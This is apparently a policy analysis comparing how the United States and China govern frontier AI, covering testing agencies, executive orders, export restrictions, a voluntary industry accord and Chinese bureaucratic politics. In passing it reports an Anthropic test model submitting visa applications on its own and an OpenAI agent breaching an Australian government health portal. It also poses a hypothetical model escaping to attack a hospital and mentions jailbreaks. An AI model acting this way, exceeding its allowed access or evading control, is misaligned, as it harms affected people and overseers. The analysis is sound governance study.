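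| Diplomacy | Treasury, State Department | Treasury is new to AI, and State has few formal tasks |
| Political authorisation | The president and his chief of staff | Commands only the executive branch |

The American safety institute announced at the time of the Bletchley Park summit is now called CAISI. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Asia Society considers it the government's largest source of expertise in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models, and its testers work closely with the companies' staff. CAISI can recommend, but not order, that a company fix a model or hold it back.

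The NSA, the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, has some of the government's best hackers. Its director also leads US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks. The agency has much the same conflict of interest as China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), because a model that finds software flaws threatens American networks but could also help American spies.

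The NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear security arm, has the longest record of classified testing. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. They also worked with Anthropic to develop classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear questions. In June 2026, the Asia Society described the NNSA and the laboratories as the only parts of the government that had run classified tests of frontier models on an ongoing basis.

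The other bodies mostly coordinate, promote or negotiate. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has only a few dozen staff, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal jobs. The Commerce Department's export office used to deal mainly with chips and chipmaking machines. The White House science office, under Michael Kratsios, has focused mostly on promoting AI.

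Treasury had little to do with AI until Anthropic announced Mythos. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, called in the heads of the largest banks the same day, and he now leads the talks with China. The State Department has a bureau for arms control and emerging technology, which would be a natural choice to handle at least some of those talks. But the main presidential directives of June 2026 gave State only one formal task, helping to write a strategy for working with allies on foreign AI threats.

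### The executive order of 2 June 2026

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on AI on 21 May, but he postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from technology leaders including David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The order he eventually signed is mainly about cyber security (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

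Section 3 leaves the definition of a "covered frontier model" to officials, who must develop classified tests of advanced cyber abilities and decide how well a model has to perform on them to be covered. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

China's draft export controls, by contrast, use a published threshold of 2 trillion parameters. Any developer can check its model against that number, although parameter count indicates little about what a model can do. The American threshold relies on a secret test, which should measure danger better, at least for hacking, but developers can't check their models against it without asking the government.

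Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cyber security agency, CISA) share responsibility for setting up this system. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others. The NSA's director makes the final determination after a further round of consultation, for which NIST is not listed. Read literally, the order gives him the power to set the threshold, but Horizon reads it as also letting him decide whether a particular model is covered. The difference may not matter much in practice, since whoever sets a secret threshold has a lot of influence over which models cross it.

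The order also provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that would get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may be well before the public launch. A developer that planned to release a model to a few banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 May could offer the government access from 30 January. The government's 30 days would then end two months before the public launch, and the developer might change the model in the meantime.

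A developer can decline all of this. Nothing in the same section may be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the order sets no deadline for the government to reply to developers, and that developers would have little means of challenging a designation. The lack of an appeal is a fairly small problem for now because a designation creates no legal duty, but it would become a large one if Congress or an agency later attached restrictions to designation.

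The tests and the framework were due by 1 August. Because the tests are secret, outsiders cannot easily judge how good they are. OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluating instead.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It replaced a 2024 Biden memorandum and barred suppliers from disabling or changing AI systems that US forces depend on unless the government approves, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The Defense Department had already made deals with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). These deals give the military another way to learn what the models can do, and they probably make it easier to persuade the companies to accept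 tests they could legally refuse.

### Trouble at CAISI

The White House had already forced out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days after he started. According to the Asia Society, which cites the Washington Post, the reason was his previous job as a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Defense Department and with Sacks. The Commerce Department then chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

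In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Asia Society. Testing may have continued, and there are good reasons to keep some results secret. But published evaluations let outsiders check the government's work and are one of the few ways an agency without legal powers can put pressure on a developer.

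Horizon describes CAISI's future as an open question and mentions speculation that some of its work may move to the NSA. Such a move would bring the US government's testing closer to its security powers, which would narrow the gap between expertise and authority for hacking. It might widen the gap for other risks, because the NSA is not the obvious place to assess biology or a model's tendency to deceive its users. It could also make testers harder to recruit. The people best qualified to run CAISI have often worked for a leading developer, and Burns's removal showed them that they could lose the job because of it.

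Other agencies have had similar losses. CISA, which shares responsibility for the secret tests, was on its third acting director by June and had lost about a third of its staff in a year. The National Cyber Director's office had also lost some of its AI staff.

### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

Within weeks of an order that disclaimed any licensing of models, the Commerce Department used its export regulations to bar "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Asia Society. Officials feared that foreign adversaries or criminal groups might jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safety rules).

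This did not formally contradict the June order, whose disclaimer covers only its own section on frontier models and does not affect export law. The Congressional Research Service, apparently referring to the same action, says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The two descriptions may be compatible. A company that can't tell which of its users are foreign may have to block many Americans too, so an export control can have nearly the same effect as a recall.

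The American restriction also went further than the export controls that China proposed in October. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) would still allow online access to restricted models, whereas the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of the model itself. This may harm the United States commercially as well as diplomatically. The Asia Society thinks the episode may have pushed foreign companies and governments to consider Chinese open-weight models, which Washington can't switch off.

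The Fable 5 case is the best evidence that the US government can act against a particular model when it wants to, but it does little to show that a working system exists. The June order gave the export office no role, and no published rule would let the next developer predict whether its model would be treated the same way.

### The September accord

At the end of September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", which Trump has called "morally binding". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). According to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* from iDNES.cz, the companies promised to monitor what their AI systems can do, set up internal teams to do this, work with independent auditors and create an independent committee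 to supervise the teams.

The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, which lets CAISI evaluate its models, did not sign. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists dates that officials and the six companies agreed on at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and should have announced how its controls will keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

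An external auditor could be an improvement, since auditors could see internal models that no agency has a right to inspect. But the company would choose and pay the auditor, and a committee of its own board would review its compliance. The voluntary commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in 2024 have a similar weakness. The American accord at least has deadlines, and the president has put his name to it, so ignoring it might hurt a company politically.

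### What Jay Clayton can do

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

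"Czar" is an informal title for an official who coordinates policy across agencies and carries no legal powers of its own. The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump announced the force without explaining what powers it would have. The force's main tasks were to review how agencies learn about breaches and jailbreaks, recommend improvements, and report within 120 days on what the federal government's role should be.

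The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, and Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that this started the 120-day period. That period ends on 12 February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that a White House summary described the force itself as established for 120 days, so Clayton's coordinating role may lapse then unless Trump renews it.

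Earlier that week, the four leaders had warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But they discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. They assigned Michael to develop a system for laboratories to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems to the government. They also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. Sacks, who had reportedly helped delay the broader order that Trump was due to sign in May, will lead the study.

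The force's members can still use the powers of their own agencies. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to organise its criminal and civil cases on AI and act as its main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). These agencies can act against a company that breaks existing law, but it is much less clear what they could do about one that has merely built a dangerous model and described it honestly.

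Kupor has said that the government won't "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work.

He told CNBC that independent auditors could report to company boards and officials could still check the results, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. That would need testers, but none of the task force's four leaders is from CAISI. None is from Treasury or State either, the departments that negotiate with China.

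As of December 2026, Clayton can call meetings, make recommendations and take a problem directly to Trump, but by the five-function test he does not own frontier AI. His position resembles the one that China's economic planners at the NDRC reportedly hold, except that Trump announced Clayton's publicly and gave it a time limit. In his permanent job, Clayton leads the collection of intelligence on foreign AI under the June memorandum, so he may have clearer authority to gather information about Chinese models than about American ones.

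### The two systems compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | No general federal duty to submit a model before release, but export law can restrict one | Public services must file, while internal use and research are exempt |
| Testing ability | Specialists inside the government at CAISI, the NSA and the NNSA | Capable institutes, but no empowered national tester |
| Access to laboratories | Voluntary agreements and military contracts | Consent for most testers, although security agencies can demand help |
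| Legislature | Congress can pass laws, hold hearings and withhold money | The National People's Congress works under Party leadership and has passed no comprehensive AI law |
| Courts | Independent, but cautious about national security | Under Party oversight |
| States and provinces | States can pass their own AI laws, which the president opposes | Local offices apply central rules and promote local companies |
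| Party control | Competing parties, with political appointees at the top of agencies | One party directs ministries through its commissions |
| Staff turnover | High, especially when the presidency changes | Apparently lower among civilian regulators, with purges in the military |

Congress could decide whether testing is compulsory, and members have proposed bills that would require tests of some models before deployment. Members can also publicly challenge the president, as Senator Elizabeth Warren did when she demanded hearings on whether the military's rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed. Congress also has influence through funding, because the June order relies on existing budgets and Treasury did not specifically ask for money to run the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order created.

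American courts offer developers limited protection. The June order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim, and the possibility of losing in court probably makes officials more careful. A Chinese developer can sue an agency too, but the Party oversees both the agency and the court.

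States can act without Washington's permission, as California did with SB 53. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that called for a national framework to override state AI laws that hold back innovation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes instructions to the FTC and the FCC to look for ways to limit the states. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, so he needs Congress or the courts. A Chinese province that passed a rule the leadership disliked could not hold out this way.

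Elections partly explain the difference in turnover. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, and the Geneva talks with China did not continue under him. Zhuang Rongwen, by contrast, has led the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) since 2018. A regulator who serves that long may keep seeing a new technology in terms of the old one, but foreign negotiators have time to get to know him.

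### One dangerous model in each country

Suppose a company in San Francisco and another in Hangzhou each train a closed model that can break into a typical hospital network without human help. Both companies start using their models internally to write code. Neither model has escaped or attacked anyone.

**Who learns of it.** Each company's staff would know first. The San Francisco company might tell CAISI under a voluntary agreement, or ask the government whether the model was covered. If it had signed the September accord, its auditor might also find out. But Michael's reporting system is meant for breaches, jailbreaks and similar failures, and a strong result in an internal test does not clearly count as one. A company that kept quiet would probably not break any federal rule, though California's law might require some disclosure to the state.

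The Hangzhou company would have nothing to file with the CAC yet, but an ethics review or a report of flaws in its own products might reveal the model. In both countries, the government would depend heavily on the company's honesty when an early warning would be most useful. Once Chinese officials became suspicious, however, the MSS or the police could demand records and technical help under general security laws. American officials would usually have to ask for voluntary cooperation or find a legal ground for an investigation.

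CAISI could examine the model and the NSA could run its classified tests if the San Francisco company agreed. They would have up to 30 days under the June framework, and perhaps longer under CAISI's agreement. The NSA could compare the model with real hacking tools that it would never show a private laboratory.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory or one of the industry ministry's institutes could test the Hangzhou company's model if the company let them. The MSS and the military have the hacking knowledge for a more realistic test, but there is no public procedure for them to work with the civilian testers. I expect the American test would be better, but it would also be easier for a company to refuse.

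No American agency has a general power to stop a company from offering a frontier AI model to Americans. The Commerce Department could restrict foreigners' access, as it did with Fable 5, and that might delay the whole launch. Wiles or Bessent could call the company's chief executive, who might hold the model back to protect the company's government contracts. If the company released it anyway, the FTC and the Justice Department would need evidence that it had broken a law before they could act.

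The CAC could hold up a Hangzhou company's public chatbot by not completing its filing, but it would need to know of a reason to do so, and the filing might not reveal one. If the company only wanted to sell access abroad, neither the CAC's 2023 measures nor MOFCOM's draft rules for restricted models would clearly stop it. Neither China nor the United States has a routine procedure for making a company stop using such a model internally.

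Probably nobody would tell the other government as long as the model stayed where it was, since the incident channel is for things that have gone wrong. The NSA would not want Beijing to know how well an American model could hack, and the MSS would not want Washington to know how well a Chinese one could.

If the San Francisco model escaped and shut down a hospital in Shanghai, the company might notify Michael's office, if his system was working by then. Clayton's group could bring in the NSA to find out what had happened, and Bessent would be the natural person to contact He Lifeng, his counterpart in the dialogue. This route is a little clearer than the Chinese one, but it involves at least three agencies, and no public document makes anyone responsible for sending the final message to China. Australia has already reported a similar incident, according to VOA, in which an OpenAI agent breached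 one of its government's health data portals.

### Differences of degree and of kind

Most of what happens to the two models differs only in degree. Both companies could keep a dangerous ability secret for months. Both governments have hackers who understand the danger but might want the model, and coordinators who can't command everyone they need. The United States leads in testing, but that lead isn't permanent. Beijing could give one of its institutes a mandate and a budget fairly quickly, and Washington could lose much of its advantage by driving away the few people who know how to test models.

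China requires a filing, while the June order expressly avoids a licence. This is a fundamental difference for political content, but I think the difference is smaller than it looks for hacking ability. China's compulsory procedure was not designed to detect dangerous hacking ability, and the United States has a suitable test that a company can refuse. Beijing could add a hacking test to its procedure, or Congress could make the American test compulsory. Either change would bring the two systems much closer without altering the rest of either one.

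China differs in kind from the United States because the Party's leaders could end the division of authority if they wanted to. If the Politburo Standing Committee decided that one body should take charge of frontier AI, it could make the ministries, provinces, legislature and courts comply, and it could bring in the army through Xi. Trump could give Clayton authority over much of the executive branch, but Congress could refuse to fund him, a court could rule against him, California could keep its own law, and the next president could abolish his job. The US constitution is part of the reason authority in Washington is divided.

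Outsiders can also see more of the disorder in the United States than in China. Newspapers reported Burns's removal within days, OpenAI argued in public about which agency should test its models, and a senator attacked the president's memorandum. Similar disputes in Beijing would leave at most a changed order of signatures or an oddly worded article by a minister. The United States may therefore seem more chaotic than China partly because its officials argue publicly, so counting known disputes is a poor way to judge which government is more divided.

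## Why no single body has been put in charge

The Politburo Standing Committee could put one body in charge of frontier AI at any time, but it has not done so in the three years since China's first rules on generative AI. Scholars and analysts offer four main reasons. Chinese agencies may be stuck in bargaining that none of them can win, or Xi Jinping may want to keep the field divided. The technology may not fit within any one ministry's remit. The leaders may also care so much about growth and catching up with the United States that nobody gains from taking responsibility for the risks. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they suggest different predictions about what Beijing will do next.

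### Bargaining among equals

The oldest explanation comes from Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, who studied Chinese energy projects, including the Three Gorges dam, for *Policy Making in China* (1988). They found that authority below the top leaders was so divided that no ministry or province could push a large project through alone. Its sponsors had to win over other bodies, often by offering money or changing the plans. A project without enough support stalled or went up to the top leaders, who had many other things to decide. Scholars call this model fragmented authoritarianism.

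Andrew Mertha revised the model in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009), after studying disputes over hydropower dams. He still described the bureaucracy as divided but argued that journalists, campaign groups and officials from weaker agencies could now join the bargaining, often by presenting an issue in a way that attracted allies.

If this model explains AI policy, drafts should soften as more bodies become involved, and disputed tasks should be assigned to nobody. The 2023 measures for generative AI fit well, because the CAC dropped its demand for guaranteed truth and six other bodies signed the result. Mertha's version of the model fits better than the original, since scholars and Baidu had pressed for the same change. The May 2026 opinions on agents also fit, because they leave many security duties without an enforcer, as one would expect if three agencies agreed that the duties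 were needed but not on who should enforce them.

Bargaining between ministries is a poor explanation of why China's leaders haven't put one body in charge of AI, though it better explains why AI documents are vague. In 2023 the leaders took some data policy away from the CAC, cut back the science ministry's work and created a new data agency. Ministries evidently can't block a reorganisation that the leadership really wants.

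### Whether Xi divides the field on purpose

The Asia Society describes China's AI governance as "fragmented by design", with agencies pursuing overlapping agendas and checking one another's authority. It thinks this fragmentation has increased since the 2022 Party congress, as Xi has balanced his senior colleagues' portfolios instead of putting all of AI under one chain of command.

A leader might prefer to keep authority divided. An official who controlled the testing and release of the most capable models, as well as the supply of chips, could become a rival to him. Competing agencies also give a leader several sources of information, so he depends less on any one of them.

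If this view is right, we would expect Xi to give each new power over AI to someone who doesn't already hold a related one. The current portfolios roughly fit this pattern, with the internet, science, industry and the talks with Washington each under a different leader. The 2023 reform also moved some data policy from the CAC to the state's economic planners.

Other cases fit less well with the idea that the leader is worried about concentration of power. The NDRC has gained an informal coordinating role, the data agency, the AI Plus campaign and a say over foreign takeovers. He Lifeng received the AI dialogue on top of finance and trade, and he still has allies inside the NDRC.

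The division of portfolios may also be routine. China's vice premiers have long divided up the work of government, so industry and finance would probably have gone to different people even without large language models. The Asia Society's evidence for a deliberate design is mostly the pattern itself, so the claim is plausible but very hard to test without knowing what Xi said when he assigned the jobs.

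### A technology that crosses jurisdictions

The third explanation applies to any government organised by subject, not only China's. If a model can write malware, design proteins and run a factory, such a government will have trouble assigning it to one body. If this explanation is right, countries with quite different political systems should end up with similar divisions of responsibility.

Many countries divide AI governance among several bodies. The United States spreads the work over at least eight. In April 2026 the Dutch government published a draft law that gives AI supervision to eight existing regulators and creates no new one, as Mondaq's *Dutch Implementation Of The AI Act* explains. The Dutch government reasons that risks arise in particular settings, such as banks and hospitals, which those regulators already know. Governments can therefore divide AI oversight for practical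 reasons, so fragmentation in China is not by itself evidence that Xi is managing his rivals.

The Dutch draft also requires the regulators, two of which have a coordinating role, to sign formal agreements on sharing information and interpreting key terms consistently. The three Chinese bodies that issued the opinions on agents promised a "coordinated working mechanism" but published no such arrangements. A government may have to divide the work of regulating a technology that crosses jurisdictions, but it can still specify how the regulators will work together.

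It also doesn't rule out a single supervisor for the models themselves. The European Union's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national regulators handle most uses of AI. The office has no authority over the military or intelligence agencies, so it would fail the five-function test of ownership, but developers at least know which office will ask about their models.

China can create specialised units for a new technology. Drones and air taxis involve the aviation, industry, police and military authorities. The NDRC set up a department for this "low-altitude economy" in December 2024, and the civil aviation regulator has since added one for low-altitude safety, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*. Beijing still split promotion from safety, but it gave each a named department, whereas frontier AI safety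 has none.

The Asia Society suggests that China may not have put a single body in charge of frontier AI because too little time has passed. The United States set up an atomic energy commission only after it had built the bomb, and governments created new financial regulators after the crash of 2008. If China is following a similar pattern, it should eventually put one body in charge, perhaps after an accident.

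### Growth before frontier risk

AI Frontiers concludes that frontier safety is a secondary priority for China, behind AI development and economic growth, both at home and abroad. Individual officials also have little incentive to take charge of it. A minister who did would get the blame if a model caused a disaster, or if safety tests put Chinese companies further behind American ones, but would get very little credit for preventing a disaster.

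If this explanation is right, agencies will compete for budgets, industrial projects and diplomatic roles, but not for responsibility for dangerous models. It will also be much clearer who is in charge wherever the leaders feel directly threatened.

The CAC clearly leads on political content, with a filing procedure, local offices and penalties. Political content crosses jurisdictions at least as much as hacking ability does, because a chatbot in a school, a hospital or a bank can say something the Party dislikes. This makes it the best test of whether the technology's breadth or the leaders' general dislike of powerful subordinates prevents one body from taking the lead, and neither did so here. The CAC had a head start because it already policed the internet, but the leaders also gave it the backing to use that position.

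The draft export controls point in the same direction, because the licences for publishing a large model's weights would be automatic.

Some events count against this explanation. Several research institutes competed in 2024 to become China's safety institute, so they saw an advantage in running at least the testing. But they wanted recognition and funding, and none asked for the power to stop a model. The state security minister's article of September 2026 is harder to reconcile with the explanation, because he asked for a supervision platform and new laws. The NDRC's public statements have also begun to change. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that on 3 November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said developers must disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He also promised companies transition periods and room for trial and error, so growth was still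 a concern.

### Whether control has already moved to the centre

All four explanations assume that authority over AI is scattered, but some scholars dispute this. Bartley (2025) argues in *China's AI Development Trajectory* that fragmented authoritarianism no longer describes technologies that the Party considers strategically vital. He calls the change "securitisation", meaning that leaders treat a subject as a matter of national security and take closer control of it.

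Bartley's main example is semiconductors. Beijing wanted China to make 70 per cent of its own chips by 2025 and left much of the effort to subsidies and local governments, which often put their own economic interests first. By 2024, China was making about 30 per cent, according to estimates. Central planners have coordinated AI and chips more tightly since 2022, and in July 2025 Xi publicly criticised local officials for reckless investment in strategic industries. Bartley concludes that the system is a hybrid, in which local bargaining survives where markets dominate and the Party commands where it sees a strategic need.

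He is probably right about the provinces. A mayor has less freedom to start his own AI programme than he had in 2017. But tighter control from Beijing doesn't determine which office there is in charge. The CAC and MIIT can both gain power over a company in Hangzhou and still be unable to give each other orders. The party commissions are the usual evidence of recentralisation, but none of them directs the others either.

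Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, goes further and describes Chinese AI as a "single, state-directed project". He traces the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work, from the national plan of 2017 through Xi's speeches to the AI Plus plan of 2025. He also finds it in local schemes, including a Beijing institute founded in 2020 with support from the city and two ministries, and competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui.

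This is good evidence of a shared ambition but weaker evidence of a single project, since his own examples involve different ministries and provinces running their own programmes. The ambition is to build advanced AI, and a government can be united behind it and still have nobody responsible for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

The companies don't behave much like branches of one project either. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents. The state typically held minority stakes in AI firms and influenced strategy through board seats or special shares, while the founders often ran the business. Local governments relied more on subsidies than on orders. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents can't reveal every channel of influence, so their evidence weakens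 the claim that China runs AI as a command economy but doesn't disprove it.

Another objection is that dividing authority is not a problem. Legal 500 describes a "coordinated regulatory model", with the CAC in the central role and other regulators covering their own sectors. Most governments work like this. In China, the ministries also answer to one party, which can discipline officials who refuse to cooperate and settle any sufficiently important dispute.

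"Division of labour" seems to be a fair description of how China governs public-facing AI services. The CAC handles the filings, and the financial regulator can deal with an AI that approves loans. But a division of labour fails when no one is assigned a task, such as testing a model that a laboratory uses only internally. The Party's ability to settle disputes is little help there, because a problem has to reach the leaders first.

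### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Much of what has happened so far fits at least two of the explanations. Future decisions could provide evidence for one over another, especially the text of an AI law or the next reorganisation of the central government, which would come in March 2028 on the usual five-year cycle.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
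| Bargaining | A law full of duties for "relevant departments", softened in each draft | Leaders quickly impose one agency on unwilling ministries |
| Deliberate division | New powers go to different leaders, with only Xi above them all | Xi gives one colleague testing, release and the talks with Washington |
| Crossed jurisdictions | Similar divisions in most countries, whatever their politics | Other governments combine the work successfully and China does not |
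| Growth first | No strong owner until an accident or a threat to the Party | A strong owner appears without a shock and at a clear cost to industry |

A serious accident caused by a Chinese model would provide the best evidence of why no single body has been put in charge. If the leaders had delayed to protect growth, they would have a new reason to appoint one and could do so within weeks. If Xi wanted the field divided, he would be more likely to create a committee that included several of his colleagues. A joint notice from seven ministries, each promising to do more, would suggest that the outcome still depended on bargaining between ministries.

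On present evidence, the priority on growth best explains why the leaders haven't intervened, and bargaining best explains the documents ministries produce in the meantime. Deliberate division could be an important part of the explanation, but it has the least direct evidence.

### The scholars' proposal for a national AI office

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, has proposed a single regulator, the National AI Office, in a model AI law. The team published the model law in August 2023 and has revised it twice, most recently in March 2025, but it has no legal force. *Analyzing an expert proposal for China's artificial intelligence law* (Webster, 2023) describes the office as a way to prevent regulatory fragmentation.

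The proposal's main instrument is a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a government permit. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI explains in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) that companies would need the permit before developing or releasing anything on the list. The requirement could therefore cover a dangerous model still at the research stage, a stage the CAC's measures exempt. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on, would also need a yearly report from an independent body made up mostly of outsiders.

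Zhou found the draft vague about what goes on the list, which is the hardest question. The draft did not explain how officials would draw up the list or how the permits would relate to existing ethics reviews. An office that listed "models able to attack critical infrastructure" would still need someone to test models for that ability.

The proposed office's rank would matter as much as its powers. A national law would give it firmer legal ground than any departmental measure, but if it ranked below a ministry, it would struggle to get anything from MIIT or the police that they didn't want to give. No civilian office could plausibly rank high enough to command the army. The proposal would therefore create a licensing authority, which China lacks, but would not put one body fully in charge.

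Other scholars have written competing drafts of an AI law. One from the China University of Political Science and Law favours regulating AI according to risk and controlling advanced systems more closely. Zhejiang University published another in October 2026. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) said it responded to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch.

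These drafts may have little effect. The same academy produced a draft personal information law in 2005, at a government office's request. The law that took effect in 2021 contained little of that draft, because the technology and related laws had changed so much.

### The state of the AI law in 2026

China's State Council first announced plans for an AI law in 2023. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the government has not published a draft.

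Official promises became somewhat firmer during 2026. In March the legislature's standing committee planned only "further research", according to Cao and Jiang (2026), in *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*. The State Council's plan in May included accelerating comprehensive legislation, but the 14 bills it intended to submit did not include an AI law, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). On 3 November Wang, the NDRC official, promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" law, as reported in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later the standing committee passed laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica and ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), but China still had no AI law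 of its own.

It is unclear which agency will write the law. The justice ministry coordinates legislation and has spoken about this law several times, the NDRC made the most recent promise, and the CAC wrote most of the rules that the law would build on or replace. The State Council's plan names the drafters beside each bill. When an AI bill appears there, those names will be one of the best public clues to which agency is winning control of AI governance, since an agency that writes a law has a chance to give itself the main role.

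A comprehensive law could also leave the present division in place. Wang spoke of a legal framework and of safety standards covering a model's whole life, which existing ministries could enforce between them. Some Chinese experts don't want to hurry such a law. According to the analysis from Fudan University, a rushed law might fail to keep pace with the technology. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* recommends writing rules for particular sectors first, and turning the filing and security assessment rules into higher-level law when the time is right. The second step would strengthen the CAC's legal position without requiring a new regulator.

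### The 2018 merger of competition enforcement

China has merged rival regulators before. When its Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in 2008, three bodies enforced it. MOFCOM reviewed company mergers, the NDRC handled abuses involving prices, and the State Administration for Industry and Commerce handled most other abuses. Two agencies could therefore investigate the same manufacturer if it fixed its dealers' prices and also forced them to buy unwanted products.

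In March 2018 the leadership moved all three teams into a new State Administration for Market Regulation. The NDRC and MOFCOM, both powerful, lost responsibilities they had held for a decade. This is fairly strong evidence that bargaining among ministries does not make a single regulator impossible.

The 2018 merger was much easier than one for frontier AI would be. It did not involve intelligence officers or soldiers, and the three teams did similar work under the same law, so officials could largely continue their existing work. Frontier AI has no such law, and the work of governing it ranges from testing software to negotiating with Washington.

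Creating a single regulator also did not immediately lead to tougher enforcement. The new administration opened its case against Alibaba in December 2020, more than two years after the merger and in the same month that the Politburo called for stronger action against monopolies. It fined the company about 18.2 billion yuan the following April. A national AI office might likewise do little about a major developer until China's leaders made clear that they wanted it to act.

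Merging only the institutes that test frontier AI models would most closely resemble what happened in 2018, because they already do similar work and much of the dispute is over whose results count. The Asia Society thinks the dialogue with the United States could push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few members of CnAISDA and give them real powers.

### What division costs and what it buys

Companies notice fragmentation mainly as duplicate work. The National Data Administration added to it on 27 November 2026 with a draft policy on data for AI. Most of the draft concerns how developers may obtain and use data, but it also includes instructions to prevent illegal output, prepare for emergencies and handle users' complaints, according to 經濟通. The CAC's 2023 measures already cover illegal output and complaints, so a developer could satisfy one agency and then have to explain itself to the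 other. The draft would, however, let a company cite reasonable precautions it had taken in its defence.

Gaps in oversight are more dangerous than duplication, and companies have little reason to complain about them. A developer loses some time when two agencies examine the same chatbot, but if neither agency examines the model the developer uses internally, officials may not learn what that model can do until it has harmed people.

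China's speed of response has varied. The Chinese article *Needs, Experiences, and Pathways for Building China's Artificial Intelligence Governance System* names both institutional fragmentation and delayed responses as weaknesses of the present approach. Yet the CAC already oversaw chatbots, and it and its partners finished their rules on generative AI within about eight months of ChatGPT's release, which is fast for any country. The monitoring and emergency systems that Xi requested in April 2025 have progressed much more slowly, with no particular body responsible for emergencies.

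Dividing authority also has benefits. Local governments can try out rules before Beijing adopts them. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes local AI laws as a way of scouting ahead for national safety rules. Sector regulators also know what a central AI office would take years to learn, such as how a hospital buys software or why a bank rejects a loan.

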